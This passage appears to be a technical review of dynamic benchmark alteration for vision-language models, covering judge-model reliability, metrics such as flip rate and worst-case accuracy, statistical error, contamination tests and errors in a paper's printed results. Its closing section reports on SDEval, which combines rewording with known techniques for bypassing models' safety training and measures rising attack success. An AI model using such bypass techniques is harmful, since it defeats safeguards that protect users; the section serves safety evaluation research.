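The share *e* includes only answers that the alteration made wrong. Many benchmarks have faults before any alteration, and *DatBench* reports that up to 42% of the examples in certain datasets are mislabelled or ambiguous. These faults lower a good model's score on both the original and the altered version, so they have little effect on the drop between the two.

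The possible error is much larger for measures that depend on several versions of the same item. If a tester uses ten paraphrases of each question and each has an independent 3% chance of being faulty, about 26% of the questions will have at least one faulty paraphrase. These faults alone could make a robust model seem to change its answer on a quarter of the benchmark. Rosenfeld and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B to make its ten paraphrases "semantically equivalent", but they do not describe checking whether it did.

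VLB's practice of falling back to the original item has the opposite effect. If a share *f* of the altered set is unaltered originals, the model's score doesn't drop on those, so the measured drop is only (1 − *f*) times the drop on the items that did change. An item falls back only after five rejections, and added objects on MMBench averaged 0.44 rejections per item, so *f* is at most 8.8% there. At that limit, a true drop of 6 points would be measured as 5.5.

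The effect is probably smaller. If every version had the same chance of rejection, only about 0.3% of the items would fail five times in a row. Some pictures are harder to edit than others, so the real share is likely higher than that. The unaltered items are still a weakness in a contamination test, because a model that has memorised them will recognise exact copies.

Discarding failed items, as Zhou and colleagues do, keeps unaltered items out of the test but can bias the comparison in another way. Suppose a model scores 60% on 1,000 original items, and the judge discards the altered versions of 100 items on which the model had scored 40%. The model's accuracy on the originals of the remaining 900 is 62.2%, so a tester who compares the altered score with 60% would understate the drop by 2.2 points. The comparison is fair only if the tester also leaves out the originals of the discarded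 items.

### How reliable judge models are

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, measured how often current models miss errors when they act as judges. Their benchmark, FOCUS, has about 4,000 pairs of a good output and an altered version of it. About 3,000 of the alterations introduce a deliberate error, and about 1,000 are harmless. About 42% of the pairs are written answers about images, and the rest are images generated from text. Human annotators checked every pair.

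The pairs of generated images are closest to VLB's task. For these, Gemini 3 Pro Image edited a good picture so that it no longer fitted its description, for example by changing a colour, moving an object or turning one chair into several. The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. The table gives the range of results across the four judges and the prompts.

| How the judge works | Real errors missed | Harmless changes correctly ignored |
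|---|---|---|
| Scores one picture at a time | 32–56% | 40–68% |
| Scores a picture against a good reference | 22–30% | 30–36% |
| Compares two pictures overall | 32–36% | 18–35% |
| Compares two pictures on named criteria | 18–26% | 11–19% |

Judges that compared two pictures on named criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, missed the fewest errors. They also raised the most false alarms, preferring one picture in more than four-fifths of the pairs where both were equally good. This is a reasonable tradeoff for checking altered items, because a false alarm leads to another attempt at generating the item, while a missed error puts a wrong answer into the test. But a judge that rejects too often also causes more items to be replaced by the original or dropped from the test.

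These rates don't transfer directly to VLB. Khan and colleagues deliberately kept the errors subtle and asked which picture was better. VLB's judge only has to decide whether a known edit affects one answer, which should be easier. But InternVL-2 dates from 2024 and is much weaker than the four models in the table. The estimate that InternVL-2 misses about a sixth of spoiled pictures is close to the best results here, so it may be a little optimistic.

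Using a stronger model or letting it reason for longer doesn't reliably solve the problem. Khan and colleagues found that a model's rank on general leaderboards poorly predicted how well it judged. When the judges compared two outputs on named criteria, more reasoning generally made them worse. Research on such judges is also recent. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) traces the first attempt to measure how well vision-language models judge to a 2024 benchmark, MLLM-as-a-Judge, and argues that existing work still hasn't examined their reliability critically enough.

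In VLB, the judge, InternVL-2, is also one of the nine models that Yang and colleagues test. If it tends to approve pictures that are easy for it to interpret, the altered items will be easier for it than for the other models. The results show no obvious advantage. After the system added objects to MMBench pictures, InternVL-2 lost 8.3 points, more than any other model, though it might have lost even more with a different judge. Repeating part of the test with a judge from another developer would show whether the choice of judge affects the ranking.

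### People, judge models and rules

Human review is the most trustworthy check, but it is slow. Yang and colleagues had 20 reviewers check 2,100 sampled items, which amounts to 42,000 votes if every reviewer voted on every item. Shah and colleagues had people check every rephrasing, which was practical because they built the dataset only once. Dynamic evaluation is meant to produce new items for each round of testing, and reviewing all of them by hand would remove much of its advantage.

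A judge model can check every item in every round. It is good at catching obvious faults, such as the laptop over the cat, but only if its prompt includes the picture and asks about the right fault. For judgements that depend on fine visual detail or how objects relate, Khan and colleagues recommend adding human review or measures designed for the task.

Rules take even less work, because they remove risky combinations of question and edit before anyone alters an image. Rosenfeld and colleagues used one to analyse their rotation results. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the questions without the pictures and asked it to pick out those whose answers could change if the image were rotated. The instructions included questions about position relative to the edges of the picture, the direction in which something faces or moves, and order along an axis, such as "third from the right". They excluded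 questions about a car's colour or about relations within the scene, such as whether a cup is on a table.

The model wrongly labelled at least one question as sensitive to rotation. The question asks whether a mural shows a woman "with her right arm outstretched", and rotating a picture doesn't turn a right arm into a left one, although mirroring it would. This kind of mistake is fairly harmless if the tester uses the rule to exclude questions, since it only removes a usable question. The opposite mistake would leave a faulty question in the test.

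Similar rules could exclude colour questions from colour inversion, and counting questions from object insertion and outpainting. The altered benchmark would then not test those skills under those changes, and the tester would need to calculate the original score on the same reduced set of questions. Rules also can't prevent editing accidents, such as a balloon placed over someone's face.

The three methods work best together. Rules can remove the combinations that are bound to fail, a judge model can screen the rest, and people can review a random sample to estimate how many faults remain. Screening matters just as much when the alteration is meant to change the answer, and Park and colleagues also filter their generated images. Screening is unnecessary only for items whose answers a program calculates, as in DyVal.

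The sample that people check doesn't have to be huge. If reviewers find no faults in 300 randomly chosen items, the tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the items are faulty. Faulty answers would then lower a robust model's score by less than one percentage point. At the 4% fault rate in VLB's image changes, faulty items alone could cause a drop of two or three points.

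## Measuring a score drop

The simplest way to compare two tests is to subtract one score from the other, but the result doesn't show which items the model got right each time. A tester who keeps the individual answers can also count how many changed and check whether chance could explain the difference in scores.

The table shows invented results for a model that answers ten four-option items in their original form and in three altered versions. One version rewords the question, one adds a plain border to the image, and one shifts the image by a few pixels. The stored answer to each item is still correct in every version, and bold letters mark the model's wrong answers.

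| Item | Stored answer | Original | Reworded | Border | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B | B |
| 2 | A | A | A | A | A |
| 3 | D | D | D | D | D |
| 4 | C | C | C | C | C |
| 5 | A | A | A | A | **C** |
| 6 | B | B | B | **D** | B |
| 7 | C | C | **A** | **A** | C |
| 8 | D | **B** | D | **B** | **B** |
| 9 | A | **C** | **C** | **D** | **C** |
| 10 | B | **D** | **D** | **D** | **D** |
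| Accuracy | | 70% | 70% | 50% | 60% |

### Absolute and relative drops

If a₀ is the accuracy on the original items and a₁ the accuracy on the altered ones, then

absolute drop = a₀ − a₁

relative drop = (a₀ − a₁) / a₀

The border lowers accuracy from 70% to 50%, an absolute drop of 20 points and a relative drop of 29%. The two measures can rank models differently. A model that falls from 90% to 80% loses more points than one that falls from 40% to 32%, but it loses a smaller share of its score (11% compared with 20%).

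*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) instead divides a system's accuracy under faulty conditions by its normal accuracy. For the border, this ratio is 0.71. The paper caps the ratio at 1, so a system that improves gets the same value as one that doesn't change.

With several altered versions, the tester also has to choose between reporting the average drop, which is 10 points here, and the largest, which is 20. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which uses text-only benchmarks, reports the largest drop within each group of changes. This shows how far the score can fall, but the largest of several noisy drops tends to be above zero even if none of the changes has any effect.

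### Changes that cancel out

Rewording leaves the score in the table at 70%, yet item 7 goes from right to wrong and item 8 from wrong to right. That is 10% of the items in each direction, so a fifth of the answers have flipped. The flip rate counts them all:

flip rate = (altered items answered differently from the original) / (all altered items)

It is 20% for rewording, 30% for the border and 10% for the shift. *TIVS* (2026), a study of how vision-language models react to changes in their internal image data, gives the link between flips and scores. If b items go from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, out of N, then

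score drop = (b − c) / N

For yes/no questions, the flip rate is (b + c)/N, because changing the answer always changes whether it is right. With more options, a model can also switch from one wrong answer to another, as it does on item 9 when the border is added. The flip rate is therefore never smaller than the score drop, and it can be much larger.

In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) replaced technical terms in questions about breast density, for example changing "mammogram" to "image". One model, InternVL3-8B, changed 37.6% of its answers, but its accuracy rose by only 1.3 points because 675 answers went from right to wrong and 731 went from wrong to right.

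A small average drop can also include large drops on a few questions. In a text-only experiment, *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) put long strings of nonsense words before each question. Mistral-Large-3's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by three points on average, but by 53 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions.

A model can have a low flip rate and still be inaccurate, because an item that gets the same wrong answer every time never counts as a flip. For example, the model in the table answers D to every version of item 10 and is always wrong. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), which studied the effect of reordering answer options, makes the same point, but it also found that more accurate models generally flip less, with a correlation of −0.95.

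### Using all the versions of an item

Answer entropy measures how widely a model's answers to one item are spread. If pₐ is the share of versions, including the original, to which the model gives answer a, the entropy of item i is

Hᵢ = −Σₐ pₐ log₂ pₐ

Item 1 has an entropy of zero because the answer never changes. Item 6, with three Bs and one D, has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and item 7, with two Cs and two As, has 1 bit. Rosenfeld and colleagues call an item stable if its entropy is zero, so items 1 to 4 and 10 are stable. Entropy works best when there are few possible answers, since "35" and "35 mph" would otherwise count as different.

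Two further measures take the stored answer into account. Let rᵢⱼ be 1 if the model gets version j of item i right and 0 if not, with N items and m versions of each. Then

average accuracy = (1/Nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ

worst-case accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ rᵢⱼ

The minimum for an item is 1 only if the model gets every version right. In the table, average accuracy over all four versions is 62.5%, but worst-case accuracy is 40%, because the model gets all four versions right only on items 1 to 4. *DYNAMATH* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of generated mathematics questions, measures robustness by dividing worst-case accuracy by average accuracy, which gives 0.64 here.

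Worst-case accuracy gives little credit for lucky guesses. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a model guessing among five options has about a one in ten million chance of being right ten times in a row. This assumes that each guess is independent, but a model that answers B whenever it is unsure will get every version right if the stored answer is B and the options stay in the same order.

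Romanou and colleagues measure how much of the variation in right and wrong answers comes from the wording rather than from some items being harder than others. Their brittleness score is the average variance within an item divided by the total variance. If a model answers a share r of an item's versions correctly, the variance within that item is r(1 − r), which is 0.25 for item 7. The average over the ten items is 0.081 and the total variance is 0.234, so brittleness is 35%. A very accurate model has little total variance, so a few unstable items can give it a high brittleness score.

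### Correcting for guessing

A tester can estimate the share k of answers that a model knows by reversing the earlier formula for guessing among n options, s = k + (1 − k)/n:

k = (s − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

If a model guesses at random among four answer options whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 58% means it knows 44% of the answers. The other 14 points come from lucky guesses and would disappear if the tester removed the options.

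*MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on understanding the arts, applies this correction to each question separately so that it can average scores across questions with different numbers of options. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer to a four-option question scores −1/3, so random guessing averages zero.

Correcting for guessing can reverse a comparison. *PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a picture of a red pen with the answer options pen, notebook and cup. "Which object is red?" has one right answer, while "Which object is not red?" has two, so the second question is easier to guess. On MMBench, models scored higher on negated questions than on the originals before this correction, but lower after it.

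Guessing makes drops look smaller. If the share of questions a model can answer without guessing falls by 20 points, its score falls by 15 points on four-option questions and by only 10 on yes/no questions. A tester who compares raw drops on the two kinds of benchmark could wrongly conclude that the model is more robust on yes/no questions.

The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this assumption "usually totally implausible" for people taking tests, and it is doubtful for models too. If a model can always rule out two of the four options, a score of 58% means it knows 16% of the answers, and removing the options would lower its score by 42 points. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) found that models answering questions about videos kept about half of their multiple-choice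 accuracy without the video. Blind guessing accounts for some of that accuracy, but the questions and options may also give away part of the answer.

### Models near chance

A model that scores 28% on four-option questions can lose only three points before it reaches the 25% expected from random guessing. Because of this floor effect, a small drop is little evidence of robustness. On questions without options, the floor is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues found that irrelevant text hardly affected GPT-4.1's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, but its accuracy without that text was only 3.8%.

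One remedy is to compare the drop with the model's margin above chance:

(a₀ − a₁) / (a₀ − 1/n)

With four options, chance is 25%, so a model that falls from 34% to 28% loses two-thirds of its margin above chance. A model that falls from 85% to 76% loses more points but only 15% of its margin. When a model starts very close to chance, its margin is so small that the percentage lost means little.

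A strong model can lose more points than a weak one even when both are equally unstable. Suppose a change flips a share f of a model's answers, regardless of whether they were right, and each moves to one of the other options at random. If the model's original accuracy is a₀ and each question has n options, its accuracy falls by f × a₀ from right answers lost and rises by f × (1 − a₀)/(n − 1) from wrong answers corrected. The net drop is f × k, where k is the original accuracy corrected for guessing. With four options and a flip rate of 5%, a model at 90% loses 4.3 points, while one at 40% loses 1 point.

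### Trying more changes

The more changes a tester tries, the more likely it is that at least one will flip the answer. If each of m changes flips it with probability p, and the flips are independent, the chance of at least one flip is

1 − (1 − p)^m

If each change independently has a 5% chance of flipping the model's answer, the chance of at least one flip is 40% after ten changes, 75% after 27 and 92% after 50. Rosenfeld and colleagues make 27 altered images for each item. Most items may therefore flip at least once even if the model gives the same answer 95% of the time. Worst-case accuracy also falls as the number of versions rises, so comparing it between two studies is fair only if both use the same number.

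In practice, flips aren't independent, because they tend to affect the same uncertain items. If each change has a 25% chance of flipping each item in one fifth of the set and never flips the others, the average flip rate is still 5%. But after 27 changes, only about 20% of the items have flipped at least once, compared with 75% if flips were independent. *Same Answer, Different Representations* reports that placing text over images flipped 19.2% of one model's answers, and that the answer flipped at least once for 23.9% of the images. With independent flips, just two changes per image would have affected about 35%.

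### Sampling error

A benchmark is a limited sample of possible questions, so another set of similar questions would give a slightly different drop. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a single score as

√(a(1 − a) / N)

Suppose a model gets 70% of 500 items right, then 66% of their altered versions. A tester who treats the two tests as unrelated would calculate the standard error of the drop as the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 2.9 points. The 95% confidence interval for the four-point drop would then run from about −2 to 10 points and include zero.

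But the tests aren't unrelated, because each altered item has an original. Miller recommends working with the differences between paired answers. For right and wrong answers, the standard error of the drop is then

√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

If 40 items on a 500-item test went from right to wrong and 20 went from wrong to right, the score dropped by 4 points, with a paired standard error of about 1.5 points. The 95% interval runs from about 1 to 7 points, so the drop is probably real.

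McNemar's test uses only the items that changed between right and wrong. According to *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), Quinn McNemar introduced it in 1947. If the alteration is as likely to help as to hurt, b and c should split like fair coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would then happen just over 1% of the time. In the ten-item table, the border turns two right answers wrong and no wrong answers right. Two coin tosses match half the time, so that 20-point drop is not good evidence that the border lowers accuracy.

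The more answers flip in both directions, the less certain a given change in score becomes. In the mammography test, InternVL3-8B's score rose by 1.3 points, with 1,406 answers changing between right and wrong, and Nam and colleagues found that the rise could easily be due to chance. Qwen2-VL-7B's score rose by a similar 1.8 points, but only 391 answers changed, 235 for the better and 156 for the worse, and the rise was statistically significant.

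Detecting a small drop requires a large benchmark. If 12% of items change between right and wrong, as in the 500-item example, a measured two-point drop only becomes statistically significant at about 1,150 items. A tester needs about 2,350 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of that size.

Ten paraphrases of each of 500 questions give 5,000 answers, but the answers aren't independent, because a model that fails one paraphrase is likely to fail others. In Miller's analysis of MGSM, a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, treating the translations of each problem as a group almost doubled the standard error, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. A simple solution is to average the scores across each item's versions and calculate the standard error from those averages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples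 whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

### Repeated runs as a baseline

A model may give different answers to the same item because most models generate text partly at random. Rosenfeld and colleagues turned this randomness off to get repeatable answers, but that doesn't always work. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five language models ten times each with settings meant to make their answers repeatable. Accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs.

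A tester should run the unaltered items several times and measure how often the answers change. Zou and colleagues collected five responses to each of 501 questions and counted how many matched the first. The match rate was 92.5% for Gemini Pro 1.5 and 99.0% for InternVL2-76B. If 8% of answers changed after a harmless alteration, ordinary variation would explain nearly all of those changes for Gemini, but the alteration would explain most of them for InternVL2-76B.

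Repeated runs can also show that an effect is real. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested vision-language models that rate a robot's progress on a task. The ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.09 when the instructions were identical, compared with 0.52 when they were paraphrased. Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once, so they treat their estimate of wording's effect as an upper limit.

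If a tester retests every item, random variation doesn't lower the score on average, because about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. It does lower the score if the tester retests only the items the model got right the first time, since those answers can only get worse. For example, a model with a 90% chance of getting each item right will score about 90% on those items the second time, down from 100%, even if the items haven't been altered.

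Measures that ignore the direction of a change also need a baseline, because random increases and decreases don't cancel out. Zhang and colleagues averaged the size of the change on each question. To find out how much of this was noise, they compared runs without the irrelevant text with each other, then subtracted the result from their measurements.

Averaging repeated answers also makes smaller differences detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that score about 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without pairing, the gap between them has to be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing the answers reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

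### Choosing a measure

The best way to rank models is usually by their average accuracy over several versions of each item, reported with a paired standard error for each gap between models. Romanou and colleagues found that a single harmless change altered the order of six models in 63% of cases, so a ranking based on one wording may not hold for another. Some of those reversals may be noise between models with nearly equal scores. Worst-case accuracy is less suitable for ranking because one faulty version can make a model lose the mark for an item.

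If a model has memorised answers, altering the items should turn some of its right answers into wrong ones. To detect contamination, the tester should therefore look at the score drop and at whether b is clearly larger than c. The flip rate is a poor guide because it also counts changes unrelated to memorisation. Even a statistically significant drop shows only that the altered items were harder for the model. To link the drop to contamination, the tester needs a comparison, such as the drop from altering new questions that the model can't have seen.

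The flip rate measures how often a harmless change to the input changes the model's answer, and average accuracy measures how often the answer is right. Users need both figures to judge reliability, since a model can be consistently wrong. Worst-case accuracy matters most when an application asks the same thing in many forms and a single mistake has serious consequences, as it might when a camera system reads the same road sign in many frames of video.

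## Results on general image-question benchmarks

Yang and colleagues presented VLB at the ICLR conference in 2025, with results for nine vision-language models from 2023 and 2024. On SEEDBench, the strongest of these, GPT-4o, scored between half a point and seven points lower with five of the seven changes and slightly higher with the other two. The team also found a lot of overlap between three popular benchmarks and training data. They argued that altering the items reduces this contamination, but the evidence for that is weak.

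### Overlap with training data

Yang and colleagues compared the images in SEEDBench, MMBench and MME with those in three public training sets: 100 million images from LAION, 3 million from CC3M and about 100,000 from COCO-Caption. They counted a test image as contaminated if its CLIPScore with a training image was above 0.9, a threshold they chose after pilot experiments. For image-text contamination, they used GPT-4 to judge whether the matching image's caption was enough to answer the test question.

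Across the nine pairs of benchmark and training set, the highest overlap rates were 84.46% for images alone and 33.13% for images with text. The 84.46% is probably for SEEDBench and CC3M. In that pair, 35% of the questions whose images had a match could be answered from the captions, which would make the image-text rate about 30%. In every other pair that share was at least 62%, so an image rate of 84% would have put the image-text rate above 50%, which is higher than the 33.13% maximum. Such a large overlap with only 3 million images suggests that the benchmark and the training set drew on the same source of photographs.

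The survey may overcount in two ways. A CLIPScore above 0.9 shows only that two pictures look alike, and an ordinary kitchen may well have a lookalike among 100 million images. GPT-4 can also answer some questions correctly without the caption, particularly MME's yes/no questions. For MME and LAION, it judged the caption sufficient for 96% of the matched items. Giving GPT-4 captions from unrelated images would have shown how many of those were guesses. However, Yang and colleagues point out that developers train on far more than 100 million images, so the real overlap could be larger.

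The survey covers only training sets, so it doesn't establish which of the nine models trained on which images. Even a model trained on a photograph and its caption may not have memorized them.

### What each change did to the scores

For the main tests, Yang and colleagues used all of MME, 30% of MMBench and 10% of SEEDBench. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in percent and the change from its original score, recomputed from the accuracies printed in the paper.

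| Change | SEEDBench | MMBench | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.59 | 87.37 | 77.57 |
| Synonyms | 77.01 (−0.58) | 86.61 (−0.76) | 76.22 (−1.35) |
| Rephrasing | 75.89 (−1.70) | 85.84 (−1.53) | 70.99 (−6.58) |
| Relevant context | 78.29 (+0.70) | 87.60 (+0.23) | 78.03 (+0.46) |
| Irrelevant context | 74.69 (−2.90) | 81.10 (−6.27) | 73.35 (−4.22) |
| Object removed | 78.11 (+0.52) | 89.06 (+1.69) | 78.49 (+0.92) |
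| Outpainting | 73.70 (−3.89) | 85.28 (−2.09) | 72.30 (−5.27) |
| Object added | 70.91 (−6.68) | 82.28 (−5.09) | 71.04 (−6.53) |

The other models followed a similar pattern on SEEDBench. Without Qwen-VL-Chat, whose image results there are unreliable, scores fell by an average of 5.5 points with an added object, 2.9 with outpainting, 1.6 with rephrasing and 1.3 with synonyms. Removing an object raised scores by 0.4 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that extra visual content distracts the models. In one of their examples, GPT-4o answered an identification question about a picture correctly, but got it wrong after the system added a bright red sofa to the picture.

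Chance could explain many of the drops after rewording when each model is considered alone. MMBench's development set has about 4,000 questions, so 30% of it is about 1,200. If a tenth of the answers change between right and wrong, the standard error of a score drop is about 0.9 points, which is more than the 0.76 points GPT-4o lost from synonyms. But all nine models lost accuracy after both kinds of rewording, on both SEEDBench and MMBench. This suggests a real effect of a point or two, although the evidence is weaker than nine independent tests would provide because the models answered the same questions.

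The eight models rank in the same order on the original SEEDBench items, the rephrased items and the items with an added object. Replacing words with synonyms only swaps two models that were 0.14 points apart on the original items. If some models had memorised much more of SEEDBench than others, these alterations should have changed the ranking more. The result doesn't rule out leaks that all eight models share.

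The results on MME are less orderly. Adding irrelevant text lowered the nine models' scores by 12.4 points on average, compared with 2.9 for rephrasing. XComposer2, which had the highest original score, lost 18.6 points, while GPT-4o lost 4.2 and rose from seventh place to third. Distraction is a likelier explanation than memorisation, because irrelevant text leaves the image and the question unchanged, and a model that had memorised the wording should have lost more from rephrasing.

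Qwen-VL-Chat had the largest drop, from 74.36% to 39.28% on MME with synonyms. Random guessing on yes/no questions should score about 50%, so forgetting the answers can't explain a score this low. The model may have stopped giving answers that the scoring program could recognise as yes or no.

### Errors in the printed results

Several numbers in the paper are inconsistent, which affects the comparison between models more than the overall pattern. In the most serious case, Qwen-VL-Chat's row of image results on SEEDBench is identical to Monkey-Chat's. The row lists an original score of 69.58%, but the table of text results lists 63.62% for Qwen-VL-Chat on the same benchmark. Qwen-VL-Chat's real scores on the altered SEEDBench images are therefore unknown.

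On MMBench, the paper lists GPT-4o's drop with an added object as 6.68 points, which is its SEEDBench figure; the MMBench scores differ by 5.09. The changes listed for GPT-4o with relevant and irrelevant context, 0.99 and 5.51, are differences from the synonym score instead of the original score. Yi-VL-34B's drop with an added object should be 7.14, not 6.83.

The paper gives XComposer2 and TransCore-M the same outpainting result on MMBench, a score of 76.89 and a drop of 2.75 points. XComposer2 started at 84.62, so either its drop was 7.73 points or the score belongs to TransCore-M. The paper also reports that Qwen-VL-Chat's score fell by 0.85 points after outpainting, when it rose by that much. Both errors affect the paper's average outpainting drop of 2.28 points. The average recomputed from the printed scores is 2.6 points, or 2.0 without XComposer2.

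The paper's estimates of random variation are probably fractions, although they appear to be presented as percentage points. It gives the standard deviation across the five versions of one text change on MMBench as 0.0016, but a single question out of 1,200 is worth 0.08 percentage points. If 0.0016 is a fraction, the standard deviation is 0.16 points.

### Combined changes

Yang and colleagues applied the hardest pair of changes (an added object with irrelevant text) and the easiest (a removed object with relevant text) to MM-Vet, a benchmark with open-ended questions. They also added Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the models they tested.

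| Model | Hardest pair | Original | Easiest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.66 | 73.94 | 77.15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.10 | 70.77 | 75.91 |
| InternVL-2 | 36.33 | 54.49 | 68.15 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 24.22 | 47.56 | 63.02 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 22.88 | 41.88 | 64.03 |
| Monkey-Chat | 29.72 | 40.96 | 40.96 |
| XComposer2 | 30.55 | 38.48 | 60.55 |
| Yi-VL-34B | 22.15 | 30.55 | 60.22 |

Claude lost 45 points and GPT-4o lost 30. On the full MMBench, which is multiple choice, the same two changes lowered their scores by only 13 and 6 points. Answer options limit how far a score can fall, and they also show the model what kind of answer to give. When an open-ended question follows a fanciful paragraph about sofas, a model may respond to the paragraph instead of the question.

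With the easiest pair, Yi-VL-34B's score nearly doubled, while GPT-4o gained only three points. GPT-4V wrote the image descriptions in the added text, so a weaker model could use those instead of interpreting the image itself. Yang and colleagues present the two combinations as lower and upper bounds on a model's performance, but for the weaker models, the upper bound partly measures GPT-4V's ability to interpret images. Monkey-Chat's identical scores in two columns look like another copying error.

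Accuracy on SEEDBench and MM-Vet fell steadily as the team stacked an added object, outpainting and irrelevant text on the same items.

Average accuracy also fell as the outpainting ratio rose from 1.25 to 2, and each step lowered it by more than the last. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the distracting background. But the original photograph also takes up less of the new image as the ratio rises, falling from 64% to 25% if the ratio applies to both width and height. Testing plain borders of the same widths would have shown how much of the drop came from shrinking alone.

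Results on SEEDBench varied most between the hardest and easiest pairs for questions about how people or objects interact, text in the picture, and spatial relations. The team found that pictures for the interaction and spatial questions contain fewer objects, so adding one is more disruptive. A new object could also more easily change the correct answer to a spatial question, and the team didn't report the results of the human check by task. The test used a tenth of SEEDBench, which leaves few questions for the rarer task types.

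Yang and colleagues also applied the image changes to captioning, using 500 pictures from COCO-Caption. Removing an object lowered the scores of four of the six models, including DeepSeek-VL's by 7.6 points. The scores for the original and altered pictures aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4V wrote new reference captions for the altered ones. A model could lose points because its style is closer to the original captions than to GPT-4V's.

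### Whether altered items reduce contamination

Yang and colleagues give two reasons why VLB should reduce contamination. Its output is partly random, so developers would struggle to train on every possible version, and the new items are less similar to the training data than the originals. The first reason holds for future training, but not for a model that has already memorised the originals and can still recognise them after editing.

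As evidence, the team reran its contamination detector on the hardest combination and found much lower contamination rates. For images, this result is almost guaranteed. Pictures with an added object have an average CLIPScore of 0.82 with their originals, well below the detector's threshold of 0.9, so the detector would usually not match an altered picture to its original even if the original were in the training set.

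The results for text cast doubt on the detector. For SEEDBench and COCO-Caption, replacing words with synonyms cut the share of matched items that GPT-4 judged answerable from a caption from 95% to 70%. But a caption that mentions a tiled floor answers a question about the flooring whether the question says "kitchen" or "cookroom". For MME and LAION, adding irrelevant text cut the share from 96% to 55%, even though the original question was still there word for word. The captions held the same information before and after, so GPT-4 was probably responding to the wording.

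A better test was within reach, because the survey had already sorted the items into those with and without a match in the training data. The team could have compared

(score drop on matched items) − (score drop on unmatched items)

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to all the matched items and gets 70% of the others right by looking at the images. If the changes make the memorised answers useless but don't make the items harder, its accuracy should fall from 100% to 70% on the matched items and stay at 70% on the rest. If the changes only make the items harder, accuracy should fall by similar amounts in both groups. The paper doesn't compare the two groups, so it can't show that contaminated items drop more than clean ones.

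Liu and Zhang give a theoretical reason to expect a difference. They approximate how much a model's error, or loss, rises when its input changes by a small amount δ:

change in loss ≈ gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g and H are the slope and curvature of the loss at the original input. For a memorised item, the slope is close to zero and the curvature is high, so a tiny change to the input has little effect on the loss, but a moderate one raises it sharply. If this is right, moderate edits should reduce performance more on contaminated items than on clean ones, which the missing comparison would have tested.

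The scores allow a rough limit on memorisation. If a change stops the model from using anything it memorised, makes no question harder and leaves every reference answer correct, the share of items the model had memorised is the score drop divided by its error rate on the altered items. For GPT-4o on SEEDBench, this gives 2.5% with synonyms, 7% with rephrasing, 15% with outpainting and 23% with an added object. These estimates differ ninefold for the same model and items. Synonyms may leave most of the memory intact, or the image edits may make the questions harder, and the scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

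Some of the drop from altering images is not due to memorization. Across the three models retested with BrushNet, the average drop from adding an object shrank from 5.2 to 3.8 points, so about a quarter of the original drop seems to depend on the editing tool.

### Safety benchmarks

In *SDEval*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to benchmarks that test whether a model responds safely to harmful or sensitive requests. They worried that models might have memorized the safe responses to published items.

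The text changes replace up to five words, paraphrase the request, add descriptions, introduce typos, mix several languages in one sentence or ask the model to answer step by step. The image changes pad and flip the picture, invert its colours, insert objects or text, or restyle it as a watercolour, sketch or comic. In another image change, GPT-4o captions the picture and Stable Diffusion generates a new one from the caption.

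Cross-modal changes use an altered picture to change the text, or vice versa. For example, GPT-4o can describe an altered picture, and the description then goes before the original request. A new picture can also be generated partly from an altered request. This group also includes two known techniques for bypassing a model's safety training.

For the main results, Wang and colleagues chose the changes that had lowered performance the most in preliminary tests. They combined word replacement with a known attack technique, so the drops are closer to a worst case than to the effect of ordinary rewording.

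InternVL-3-78B's safety reportedly fell by nearly 10% on the benchmark MLLMGuard, which matches the rise in its attack success score from 30.04 to 39.34 (lower is safer). The share of its responses that were fully safe and responsible fell much further, from 39.04% to a reported 21.40%, but the five category scores average 21.04%, which makes the fall 18 points. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest share of safe responses both before and after the changes, at 56.37% and 51.89%.

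On the second benchmark, VLSBench, all 17 models also gave fewer safe responses. InternVL-3-78B's rate of safe responses fell from 13.79% to 8.52%. However, its original results are identical to those of Qwen2-VL-72B in all three columns, so one set may be a copy of the other.

Tests on an older model, InternVL-Chat-V1.5, show that the share of fully safe responses is sensitive to single changes. The share was 40.19% before any change. Paraphrasing lowered it by 14 points, and padding, flipping and inverting the picture lowered it by about 4. Asking for a step-by-step answer lowered it by 9 points but raised the attack success score by only 0.26, presumably because many responses became less than ideal without becoming harmful.

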